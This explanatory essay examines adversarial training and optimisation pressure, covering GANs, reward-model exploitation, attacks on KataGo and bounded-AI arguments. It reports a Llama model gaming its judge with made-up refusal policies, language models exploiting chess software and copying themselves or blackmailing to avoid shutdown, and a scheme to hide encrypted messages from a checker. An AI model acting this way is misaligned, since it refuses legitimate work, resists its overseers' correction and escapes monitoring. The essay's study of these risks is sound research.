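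When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse harmless requests. When asked for an essay on habits for success, it wrote that a platform policy forbade essays, inserted a marker suggesting that its response had ended, and added a note praising the refusal. It then made up a policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The model used this strategy consistently in more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the strategy did not stop it from working.

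The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. When GPT-4.1 compared answers on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, this model scored 89.6%, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5.

This result weakens the common safeguard of checking a model's progress with a second, stronger judge. If both judges make the same mistake, their agreement is weak evidence of quality. The result also exposes a limit of experiments that treat a gold model as the truth, because they cannot detect the gold model's own errors. Gao and colleagues had warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge actively and that their curves might not hold for models that could.

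Panels of judges have a similar weakness when their members share the same error. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that refuse to give correct answers they can produce, because the judge in training scored answers of that kind too low. The trained model inherits the judge's error without having to search for an exploit.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The same weakness appears in programs that learn by self-play. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could make only legal moves, but during training and play it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

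The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then blocked the trick with a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a second adversary against a version of KataGo that had been protected from the first. This adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

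| Continuations KataGo explores per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it explores 4,096 continuations. Extra search helps, but it is not a practical defence because exploring 10 million continuations can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

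The adversary plays Go so poorly that it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the ring strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The strategy also beat other leading Go programs, so the flaw was not unique to KataGo.

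The developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. After further training, it still used rings and won 47% of games against the improved version at 4,096 continuations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others.

| Defence | New attack | Win rate | Continuations KataGo explores per move |
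|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | A "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| The same version | A revised ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same nine rounds | A separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

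The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes images differently. The resulting program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the original attack beat the program when it searched little, and a revised attack beat it when it searched more.

In the nine-round experiment, each new defender learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games when it searched enough. It also beat the earlier attackers. But small changes to the stones inside the ring often defeated it again, although humans found these variations no harder. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the defender.

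These defences did make some attacks harder. The revised ring attack won only 27% of its games when KataGo explored 65,536 continuations, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with the game records. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks require too much computation, and the later experiments do not rule that out.

The attacks show that a self-play program can be strong and still have an exploitable flaw. KataGo beats professionals, but it trained mainly against copies of itself, which had the same habits and blind spots. If neither copy knows how to attack a ring, misjudging one rarely loses a game. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the flaw, mainly because changing the network did not remove it. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, which would be a more direct test.

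KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, although *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* had suggested that cycles matter less as players become stronger. This cycle exists because the adversary specialises in KataGo's errors. Competition therefore does not always reward greater general ability, since an exploit that takes little effort to learn can win just as many games.

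### The dispute over generated faces

In 2022, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned an old argument about AI risk, that a machine that learned human values from examples would probably miss something small but vital. She replied that image generators had learned from examples what human faces look like, and the faces they produced left out nothing important, so perhaps a machine could learn values just as well.

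Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that nobody asks these generators for the most face-like image possible. If they did, he argued, the result would not look like a face. An AI that searches for the best possible plan would be searching for the same kind of extreme.

Critics replied that Soares had misdescribed the technology, because a generator samples from what it has learned and does not maximise a "face" score. Setting its input noise to the most probable value, zero, gives an ordinary face. His defenders answered that the most typical output is different from the highest-scoring one. The most probable essay may be very dull, so someone who wants an excellent one needs a reliable way to recognise excellence.

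The evidence supports Grace's claim about the generators: the best GANs produce varied and realistic faces, so a network can learn a complicated human concept from examples. Her critics are also right that a judge can do well on ordinary examples but fail when an optimiser searches for its errors. Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test, which included GANs trained on celebrity faces, comes close to what Soares had in mind. It did not search for the single highest-scoring image, but it pushed the images toward higher scores, and the faces got worse.

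Some critics proposed making plans the way image generators make images. A generator would propose realistic plans, a judge would steer it towards good ones, and developers would keep improving both. Best-of-*n* sampling is a simple version of this, since every candidate comes from the generator. Gao and colleagues found that it helps up to a point and then does harm, so it reduces the problem without removing it. Soares's defenders added that staying close to typical examples sacrifices quality for safety, which matters if the best plans are unlike anything in the training data. They predicted that an image generator trained on everything except faces would produce distorted faces if a face classifier guided it. That experiment would test how far a judge can safely lead a generator beyond familiar examples.

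The critics also expected a strong generator with a weak judge to produce a realistic image of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when the user had asked for a happy person, rather than Soares's image of a strange, inhuman face. The language-model experiments fit the critics' prediction better. The maths answers looked sound except for a wrong sum, and the false refusals cited believable rules. Errors like these are harder to notice than a distorted face, so a person asked to correct the judge could miss them too.

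## Why might opposed optimisers press for unlimited optimising power?

A limited task usually needs only limited ability. Arbital counts this as an advantage of AI systems that carry out separate orders, because engineers could in principle give such a system no more power than its orders require. This is harder in a contest because the ability needed to win depends on the opponent, unlike the roughly fixed ability needed to paint one car.

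The concern matters most for a *bounded component*, a part of an AI system that its designers have limited in task, effort, time and means of action. Suppose a delivery firm has an AI system that must plan tomorrow's routes by 6 a.m. Inside it, a planner trains against a disrupter. The disrupter invents road closures and breakdowns to make parcels late, and the planner looks for routes that still deliver them on time. The argument against building such a pair into a limited system makes four claims:

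1. Training rewards each side for beating the other, so no fixed level of performance is enough.
2. The other side keeps improving.
3. Training produces systems that themselves search for whatever wins.
4. That search extends beyond the intended game.

If all four are true, the planner and the disrupter both gain from more computing time, more data and more influence over the firm, however much they already have. According to the argument, the routing system is then unbounded too, because it contains two unbounded parts, even though its own task ends at 6 a.m.

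### The larger number wins

Two players each write down a whole number without seeing the other's, and the player with the larger number wins a pound from the other. If the numbers are equal, neither player pays. Nobody can win more than a pound, but every number can be beaten by a larger one.

Choosing at random does not help. If one player picks any number up to a million with equal odds, the other wins by writing 1,000,001. Even if the random choice has no upper limit, some number beats it 99% of the time, and a larger one 99.99%. Each player could therefore switch to a strategy that wins almost every game. They cannot both be winning almost every game already, so at least one always gains by switching, and the game has no equilibrium.

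A cap creates one. If 100 is the largest number allowed, both players write 100 and neither can do better.

Gradient training behaves the same way. Suppose the chance of winning depends smoothly on the difference between the two numbers, as in the Elo system, and both players start at 0. With a step size of 0.1, each number rises by 0.025 per step. After 1,000 steps, both players have reached 25, and each still wins half the time. If the numbers are capped at 10, both players reach the cap after 400 steps and stay there.

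The choice of cap matters. Suppose the players may write any number in ordinary arithmetic notation but have only one minute. A largest possible entry still exists, because a player can write only so many symbols in a minute. But a player who uses powers now beats one who writes only digits, and a player who stacks powers on powers beats both. The time limit makes the game a contest of skill with a ceiling that the players may never reach, as in chess.

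### A target that more power cannot beat

In an ideal GAN, the generator only has to match the distribution of the data. Once it does, the discriminator can do no better than chance, even with a million times more computing power.

In the two-outcome example, half of the data are A and half are B. Against a generator that produces 90% A, the best possible discriminator scores 0.203 more than it would by guessing. Against one that produces 51% A, it scores only about 0.0001 more, yet telling 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 examples, compared with fewer than ten for telling 90% from 50%. As the generator improves, the discriminator therefore needs more and more skill to win a reward that shrinks towards zero, whereas the next win in the number game is always worth a full pound.

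A real generator usually can't match the data exactly, and Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that a GAN with such a generator may have no equilibrium. The claim that no fixed performance is enough can therefore be true for a real GAN, though it is false for the ideal one. Even then, the difference between the generator's output and the data limits how much the discriminator can gain in the original game, however much computing power it has.

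Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, extends the GAN to tasks such as writing an explanatory document. A human, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur, both attempt the task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses who produced which result. Arthur tries to pass as Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass as Arthur while still doing the task properly. Christiano assumes that the contest ends when Eva can't tell the results apart, Arthur can't look like Hugh, or Hugh can't succeed while looking like Arthur.

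He argues that no player in this game optimises for effects on the outside world, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. He also points out that the two networks in GAN experiments had to stay roughly equal in ability. This gives engineers a reason to strengthen whichever network falls behind, so the pressure for more power can come from them even if neither network optimises for it.

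### A limit in every part

The idea that a limited system needs limited parts comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, asked readers for principles for a "Bounded Thing", an AI that would carry out a single task without destroying the world. Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He published his own list in an online novel. It applies limits to every subtask, so that the system has "no 'while' loops, only 'for' loops". A *while* loop repeats for as long as some condition holds, which may be forever, and a *for* loop typically repeats a set number of times. A system that follows the rule might look for a strategy for up to five minutes, rather than until it finds one.

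*Task goal*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, uses Disney's story of the sorcerer's apprentice to explain why a capped goal is not enough. A magic broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. The score cannot exceed 1, but the broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras might be faulty. If another bucket of water raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.91%, the expected score rises too, so the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. A broom that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of filling the cauldron to at least 90% can stop. But it might still contain an unlimited process, such as one that improves memory efficiency as far as possible, so *Task goal* also raises the question of whether every subprocess is limited.

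A discriminator's payoff, like the broom's, has a maximum that the discriminator can approach but never quite reach. Training still stops, because the surrounding program uses a *for* loop that runs a set number of rounds. A *while* loop that trained the two networks until the discriminator could only guess might never finish.

Yudkowsky's rule does not mention GANs, so applying it to them is an inference. If it does apply, the delivery firm could, under the rule, train its planner and disrupter for 1,000 rounds on one computer, but could not tell them to continue until no disruption succeeds and to rent servers as needed.

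The same example shows a gap in the argument. A planner that could use any amount of computing time still gets only what the rest of the system allocates to it. Unlimited parts make the whole system unlimited only if they can influence their own allocation or if nobody has set a limit.

Another principle on Yudkowsky's list is that the parts of a system that answer safety questions may raise a warning, but their answers should not guide the search for solutions. A GAN does the opposite, because its generator trains on the discriminator's judgement. By this principle, if a network trains the planner, the firm should not also use it to check the safety of the planner's routes.

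### Conflict by design

Yudkowsky's rule limits each part separately. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* holds that an advanced AI and its operators should never, by design, come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, the designers should first try to build an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only then think about guarding the switch. Barriers are a fallback, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they do not intend the core to melt.

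The reasoning is that designers should never run a search for ways to harm them and count on it finding nothing. The search may cover strategies they have not imagined. For example, an AI without an internet connection might persuade its operators to release it. Even if the search fails, the designers have used computing power on an attempt to defeat them.

The principle is about people and an AI, and the entry does not mention GANs, but some of its reasoning seems to apply to two components. The delivery firm's disrupter searches for ways to make parcels late, which the firm does not want. It is harmless only because it acts on simulated roads. A related test on Arbital is whether an AI would cause disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful. An ordinary image generator would still produce one image at a time, but a disrupter that could act on real roads could win by closing them. An attacker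 trained to write harmful prompts for a language model raises the same concern.

The principle also applies when one side of the contest is a safeguard. Suppose a monitor blocks routes that break the rules on drivers' rest, and the planner trains against it. The planner then gains from every illegal route that the monitor misses, so the firm is funding a search for flaws in its own safeguard. CycleGAN's hidden patterns got past its discriminators in much the same way. The non-adversarial approach would start with a planner that considers only legal routes and keep the monitor as a fallback.

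Other parts of the reasoning apply poorly to adversarial training. Arbital compares an AI that works against its operators to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast, but the opposition in a GAN is useful because the discriminator supplies the training signal. The engineers also aren't harmed when the generator wins, as long as it wins by making good pictures. But if people rely on the component that loses, the conflict between components becomes a conflict with those people.

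One answer to Yudkowsky's request even uses opposed parts as a safeguard. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023) describes a system in which one part writes text, another judges how harmless the text is, and the first trains to score well with the second. Kulveit also lists a penalty on reasoning that starts small and then rises steeply, to limit the system's power. His proposal shows that designers with the same goal can disagree about opposed parts. It is weaker evidence that such parts are safe, because language models also learned to write false refusals by training against a learned judge.

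### How far the other side can improve

No network improves forever on fixed resources. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists three reasons why a trained model falls short of the best possible score on its objective. The network may be too small to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best settings. In a GAN, each of these also limits how strong an opponent can become. The claim that the other side keeps improving therefore depends mostly on developers, who can enlarge the networks, collect more data or train for longer.

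Maier and colleagues draw the less reassuring conclusion that, because of these errors, developers cannot be sure what a trained system will do in unfamiliar situations. Developers also cannot write down exactly what they want, so the measure used in training always differs from their real goal. Stronger optimisation can make this difference matter more.

Maier and colleagues use earlier mathematical results to compare the extreme values of how well a system serves the real goal with the extreme values of the error in the measure. More optimisation keeps helping if very good systems are more common than very large errors, but if very large errors are more common, it eventually stops helping or does harm. The earlier trick that earned a score of 10 belongs to the harmful case, because an honest answer would almost never score that high.

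Developers can't tell in advance which case they are in, because that would require an exact description of the real goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs "a principled limit on optimization pressure". Developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of the network so that it cannot be optimised beyond a certain point.

This is a good reason for caution, but the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, and the view that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI is a judgement. Gao and colleagues could predict how the true score would fall only because they used a second model's score as the true score. Developers have no such measure in practice. The proposed limit has a similar problem, because developers who cannot tell where harm begins cannot be sure that stopping early leaves enough margin.

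Maier and colleagues do not single out opposed training. An opponent could help by correcting errors in the measure, as a discriminator does when it retrains. It could also move the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, so a limit that was safe at the start of training is too loose by the end.

### Systems that search

Every GAN uses an optimiser, gradient descent, to train both networks, but the trained networks are usually not optimisers themselves. An ordinary image generator turns noise into a picture in one pass, without making plans, comparing alternatives or remembering earlier pictures. It has no means of seeking more computing power and could not use it anyway. The claim that training produces systems that search is therefore false for this kind of GAN.

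Pressure for unlimited optimising power is more plausible in systems that act over many steps. In the older scheme that Schmidhuber regards as the general case of the GAN, the outputs can be actions in a changing environment, where planning ahead can help. AlphaZero searches explicitly before every move, but only through legal moves.

Maier and colleagues suggest that strong training can also produce search inside a language model. Deep learning favours simple solutions, and one general procedure can be simpler than a separate rule for every task. They cite work on models that run a form of optimisation while they answer, such as when a model works out a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

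They acknowledge that researchers only partly understand how such systems come to act as agents. Working out one task from a prompt is also very different from seeking unlimited power.

A changing opponent might strengthen the tendency. Suppose training is limited to 1,000 practice games, split equally among ten opponents. A trick that works against only one opponent can help in 100 games. With 1,000 opponents, it can help in only one game. A strategy that works against every opponent can help in all 1,000 games in both cases.

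Training against a large pool of opponents may therefore favour general methods, such as planning ahead, over narrow tricks. This inference rests on a simple count and assumes that training can find a general method.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that reinforcement-learning systems do not seek their rewards and that reinforcement learning need not produce agents. Training uses the reward to adjust a network's parameters, but the trained network need not represent that reward or aim at it. Many trained systems, including game-playing networks used without search, do nothing that resembles pursuing their own goals. Harder tasks and stronger training might still produce systems that do pursue such goals.

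### Reaching outside the game

A system that does search for ways to win may find some that its designers did not intend. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off help with many goals, so systems with very different goals might pursue them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) summarises it as the thesis that "an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power".

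A strong opponent can add to the incentive to press for unlimited optimising power. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told language models to win against a chess program. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 often exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that the program was too strong to beat by legal play. The result fits the claim well, but the experiment tested models that developers had already trained, so it does not show that opposed training caused the behaviour.

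Maier and colleagues also mention controlled experiments in which language models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. These experiments did not test whether opposed training makes such behaviour more likely. The seekers in hide-and-seek also won by unintended means, but they were not connected to anything outside their simulator.

A system's safety depends on what it can predict as well as what it can reach. One reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* gives the example of an AI that plays the game Brick-Break. If the AI chose moves by predicting their effects on the whole world, it might find ways to raise its score that have nothing to do with bricks, but its moves are probably safe if it predicts only what happens inside a simulation of the game. The reply adds that keeping a system ignorant of particular facts, such as how people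 could shut it off, can fail because ignorance gives the system a reason to learn them.

Another reply recommends physical barriers. The AI would run on special hardware, people would have to approve everything it sent or received, and its memory would be wiped after each task. A critic answered that the danger begins while the AI is working on a plan, since escaping would give it more books and computing power to plan with. Their disagreement depends largely on whether the system searches for ways to improve its own planning. The critic's point hardly applies to an image generator that produces its output in one pass. Drexler puts more trust in barriers, arguing that limits on the resources and information entering a system also limit what it can do, and that some goals give no reason to pursue power.

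Greater power can also change which strategy wins. In a further reply, Christiano imagines a cleaner who accidentally breaks a valuable vase. The owner would like to be told, and would be angrier about a clumsy cover-up than about silence. But the cleaner would get the best rating of all by secretly buying a matching vase and lying convincingly. Honesty is therefore the better strategy only until the cleaner can deceive the owner completely. A system that competes against a judge could face a similar threshold, where a little more ability suddenly makes deception the winning strategy.

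The next table applies the claims to four opposed pairs. The judgements are inferences from the evidence above.

| Pair | Is some fixed performance enough? | Do the trained systems search? | What can they reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator and discriminator | Yes, if the generator can match the data | Usually not | An image and a score |
| Two copies of AlphaZero | Yes, perfect play | Yes, through legal moves | Legal moves |
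| Language-model attacker and defender that only write text | Only if the attacker runs out of successful prompts | Possibly | Whoever or whatever reads the text |
| The same pair with software tools and an internet connection | As above | More likely, if the task rewards planning | Whatever the tools can reach |

The last pair is the one that the argument fits best. Removing the connection would change the final column without changing the contest.

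### Strong optimisation as a constraint

Drexler also challenges the idea that stronger optimisation leads to broader power. He expects advanced AI to develop mainly as a collection of services that each perform particular tasks, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. He argues that strong optimisation strongly constrains what a system does, and that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task.

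For example, suppose the delivery planner has to fit into a network of fixed size and produce each route within a second. If it used a tenth of the network to model the firm's managers, it would probably lose to a planner that used the whole network to model roads. Stronger training would then make the planner better at planning routes and leave less of the network for anything else.

This reply depends on the task and the available resources. If the managers decide which parcels count as late, modelling them may help the planner win, and stronger training would favour that modelling. If the firm enlarges the network whenever one side falls behind, space in the network is no longer scarce. As in the broom example, a bounded goal can still reward unlimited effort, so the firm has to limit the effort as well as the goal.

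Drexler's reply and Maier and colleagues' call for a limit are easier to reconcile than they appear, because Drexler defends strong optimisation of systems with narrow tasks, while Maier and colleagues worry about general-purpose systems that act with increasing independence. A small route planner could safely receive far more training than a general assistant with access to a firm's accounts.

The experiments with Go offer some support for Drexler. The program that beat KataGo was trained intensively for that one purpose and became so specialised that it lost to amateurs. But it was trained against a single frozen opponent. A planner that faced 1,000 different disrupters, each for a short time, would gain much less from a trick that worked on only one of them.

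## Is imitating examples a bounded goal?

An imitator can fail by performing too well. Suppose a program has to play chess like a club player who wins 60% of her games against a certain opponent. If the program wins 90%, anyone who counts the wins over a few dozen games can tell the two apart. The extra skill would help the program in self-play, but it lowers the program's score for imitation.

The main reason to think that imitation is a bounded goal is that an imitator has nothing more to gain once nobody can tell its output from the examples, as at the equilibrium of an ideal GAN. But the goal limits only the result, not the resources used to reach it. An imitator that still falls short could benefit from more data or computing power.

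### Meeting halfway

Imitation is harder to define when the imitator cannot do what the examples show. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a robot that copies a person stacking blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, and the person never takes that long, but the robot can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person. By many measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. One such measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original GAN's generator minimises and on which a lower score means a closer match. A robot that always fails scores about 0.59, while one that slowly succeeds 95% of the time scores about 0.66.

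In Christiano's meeting-halfway game, the person adapts too. The person, Hugh, must always succeed at the task, but he tries to do so in a way that Eva, the judge, will attribute to the AI system, Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass as Hugh. In Arbital's account, Eva gains 1 and Arthur loses 1 if she guesses correctly, and the reverse happens if she guesses wrong. All three learn from the result and play again, until one of them is stuck.

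In the blocks example, Hugh would learn to work slowly, because his speed reveals who he is. Arthur could then copy a success instead of a failure.

Arthur can learn only what both players can do in a way that looks the same to Eva. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur cannot learn to cross a room from the game, although either could cross it alone. Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure, so Eva can always identify an Arthur that keeps failing. If Arthur still keeps failing, no method Arthur can manage looks to Eva like one Hugh can manage.

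After training, Arthur usually acts alone. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects an error, everything pauses before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing that action, finds out how Eva is likely to judge, and produces his own action for Eva to compare with Arthur's.

Christiano claims that, in this scheme, only Hugh's decisions about how to do the task optimise for consequences in the outside world. He also expects Eva to discourage disasters. Hugh would be very unlikely to cause one, so an Eva that can recognise a disaster would attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur would lose the round.

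The claim is true of Arthur and Eva's scores, but their behaviour also depends on what they can affect. If Arthur could tamper with Eva's computer, he could score as well by changing the guess as by imitating Hugh. Christiano also expects that Hugh may need a lot of help from AI assistants to find a method that Arthur can copy, and those assistants might optimise for results outside the task.

### What a distinguisher can detect

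A contest like this corrects only the differences that the distinguisher detects. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) considers a system that learns to answer questions as a particular person would. If the distinguisher can assess grammar but not content, the system learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

Language models have a similar problem. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic trained only to separate experts' solutions from a model's tends to learn to judge style instead of the quality of the reasoning. The remedy is to mix the sources, so that the good examples include the model's solutions that reach the same answer as the expert, and the bad ones include experts' solutions with errors added.

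A very accurate distinguisher can reject an imitator's output for lacking details that the imitator has no means of producing. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it made whatever a classifier rated most highly, it might produce something odd, such as an extremely tiny screwdriver. If it imitated the examples instead, it should produce an ordinary screwdriver. But if it doesn't have paint in the exact shades used on the examples, the distinguisher can reject everything it makes.

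The contest then has no natural end, and a system with a budget would have a reason to spend it on paint. A perfect match is still a limited goal, but the system now benefits from using open-ended means to pursue it. Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing only the important features, although the network that selects those features may also make errors.

Some differences are easier to make than to detect. In another of their examples, one system draws cats and a second checks that the pictures contain no messages to a third. The first system could hide a message in the last binary digit of each pixel value, where a change is too small to see. In a picture with no message, these digits would be random. The first system can encrypt its message with the third system's public key, so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. Without that key, the message also looks random, so the checker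 has no effective way to find the message, even if the checker is more intelligent than the system that draws the cats.

Imitation alone does not reward a system for hiding a message. CycleGAN's generators hid information because a second loss rewarded accurate reconstruction, so the risk is greater when developers combine imitation with another objective. Letting a GAN's discriminator inspect the generator's internal workings would not solve the problem, because those workings would reveal which pictures are artificial.

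### How few examples can pass

A generator can also do well against its discriminator while producing only a small part of the data's variety. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved this for discriminators of limited size. Suppose a generator can output only *m* photographs, drawn at random from all possible photographs. A fixed discriminator's average output on these *m* differs from its average on all photographs by about 1/√m, like the sampling error in an opinion poll. A discriminator with *p* parameters can adapt to the particular photographs, which raises the difference to roughly √(p/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. About p/ε² photographs are therefore enough to keep this difference, which is the discriminator's advantage, below ε.

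This number depends on the size of the discriminator, not on how many different photographs exist. Giving the discriminator more real photographs does not help, because its size is the limit. An ideal discriminator would easily distinguish the same generator's images from real photographs. In Arora and colleagues' example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a continuous distribution and a finite sample from it is log 2, the maximum.

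They also proved that the contest can end this way. If the generator is large enough and can approximate any single image, the game has an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator can do little better than chance. This is compatible with Farnia and Ozdaglar's proof that some GANs have no equilibrium, because the generators in those GANs were too limited to match the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a small measured distance can mean either that the generator is close to the data or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference.

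Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested this with the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over half, although there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a batch of *s* images contains a near-duplicate about half the time, the generator probably produces only about *s*² different images. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person checked them for duplicates.

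| Early GAN and subject | Training images | Batch size with a duplicate about half the time | Estimated number of different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 200,000 | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes | 5,000 | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars | 5,000 | 50 | 2,500 |

The duplicates were not copies of training images, so the generators had not simply memorised the data. When Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator, the number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. This fits the theorem, though they called it a crude first test. The estimate can also be too low if a generator produces a single image very often.

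*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reported about 60,000 different faces from 20,000 training images, but it used a face-recognition network to find duplicates, so the figures are not strictly comparable. All of these GANs are old. A later one, R3GAN, produced all 1,000 kinds of image in one test, but this result does not show how many different images it could make of each kind.

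### Targets without an opponent

Likelihood training needs no distinguisher. The model assigns a probability to each real example, and training raises their average logarithm. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* calls this approach *retrodiction*, because the model must assign a high probability, in hindsight, to the answer the human actually gave.

In the two-outcome example, where half the data are A and half are B, a model that produces 90% A scores about −1.204, and one that produces 50% A gets the highest possible score, −0.693. This target is therefore bounded too, and a model reaches it only by matching the data. A model that never produces B scores minus infinity, so likelihood training heavily penalises the gaps that a small discriminator can miss. It penalises nonsense less. If a tenth of the model's output is nonsense and the rest is in the right proportions,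 the score falls by only 0.105.

Retrodiction also avoids the problem of hidden messages, because a model that wrote the same message into every cat picture would give almost all real pictures zero probability.

A distinguisher detects failures at Sudoku more easily than a likelihood score does. Suppose the human always solves the puzzle and the imitator cannot. The distinguisher can check each finished grid and reject the wrong ones. With a likelihood score, a model that fills 50 empty cells and gives each correct digit a probability of 99% has an average loss of only 0.01 per cell, but it completes only 61% of the grids correctly. In a mixed set of questions, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so a slightly high average would not reveal the problem.

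Computing a probability can also be much harder than producing an example. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) illustrates this with a text that states a large number and then its prime factors. A program can easily write such a text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A language model that writes from left to right has to state the number and then factor it, which is probably intractable for large enough numbers. A GAN's generator could avoid factoring by choosing the primes first.

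Likelihood training can still provide much of what a distinguisher does. Cao and Vempala proved that minimising the loss on the next token (a word or part of one) can produce a model whose text no distinguisher of a given size can tell from real text. The distinguisher may examine *k* consecutive tokens at a time.

The proof shows that any successful distinguisher could be used to improve the model. If the distinguisher had an advantage of ε, a slightly larger model could use the same test to correct its predictions and lower the loss by at least ε²/4*k*, which is 0.00025 when *k* is 10 and ε is 0.1. If making the model slightly larger no longer lowers the loss by that much, no such distinguisher exists, and training never has to search for one.

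The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each model size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The theorem's limit on the model's running time also grows exponentially with *k*.

Diffusion models also have a fixed target. The training program adds noise to a photograph, and the network learns to predict that noise. Because the added noise is on record, the program can check the prediction directly, without a discriminator. However, generating each picture takes many passes through the network, and engineers often bring back a discriminator to reduce that number, as in a method that *TAD* (2026) describes.

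### Learned critics for language models

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) compared likelihood training with training against a learned critic. The critic was given an answer from the model and one from an expert, and guessed which was the expert's. One task was a puzzle much like the Sudoku example, combining four numbers to make 24, which is easy to check but hard to solve. Another was general maths problems, where checking can be as hard as solving. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

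| Training | Making 24 | General maths |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 2.0% | 29.6% |
| Likelihood of experts' answers | 40.7% | 35.7% |
| Learned critic | 54.4% | 41.3% |
| Reliable checker | 57.7% | 50.9% |

The critic came close to the reliable checker on the puzzle but fell further behind on general maths, as we would expect from the Sudoku argument. Part of its advantage over likelihood training came from letting the model reason before answering. With only 256 tokens for reasoning, the critic-trained model solved 33.1% of the puzzles, fewer than the likelihood-trained model.

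Cai and colleagues also found that as the model's answers approach the experts', an ordinary critic can only guess, and its guesses become noisy rewards that make training unstable. They therefore let the critic declare a tie. Without that option, accuracy on general maths fell from 41.3% to 38.6%.

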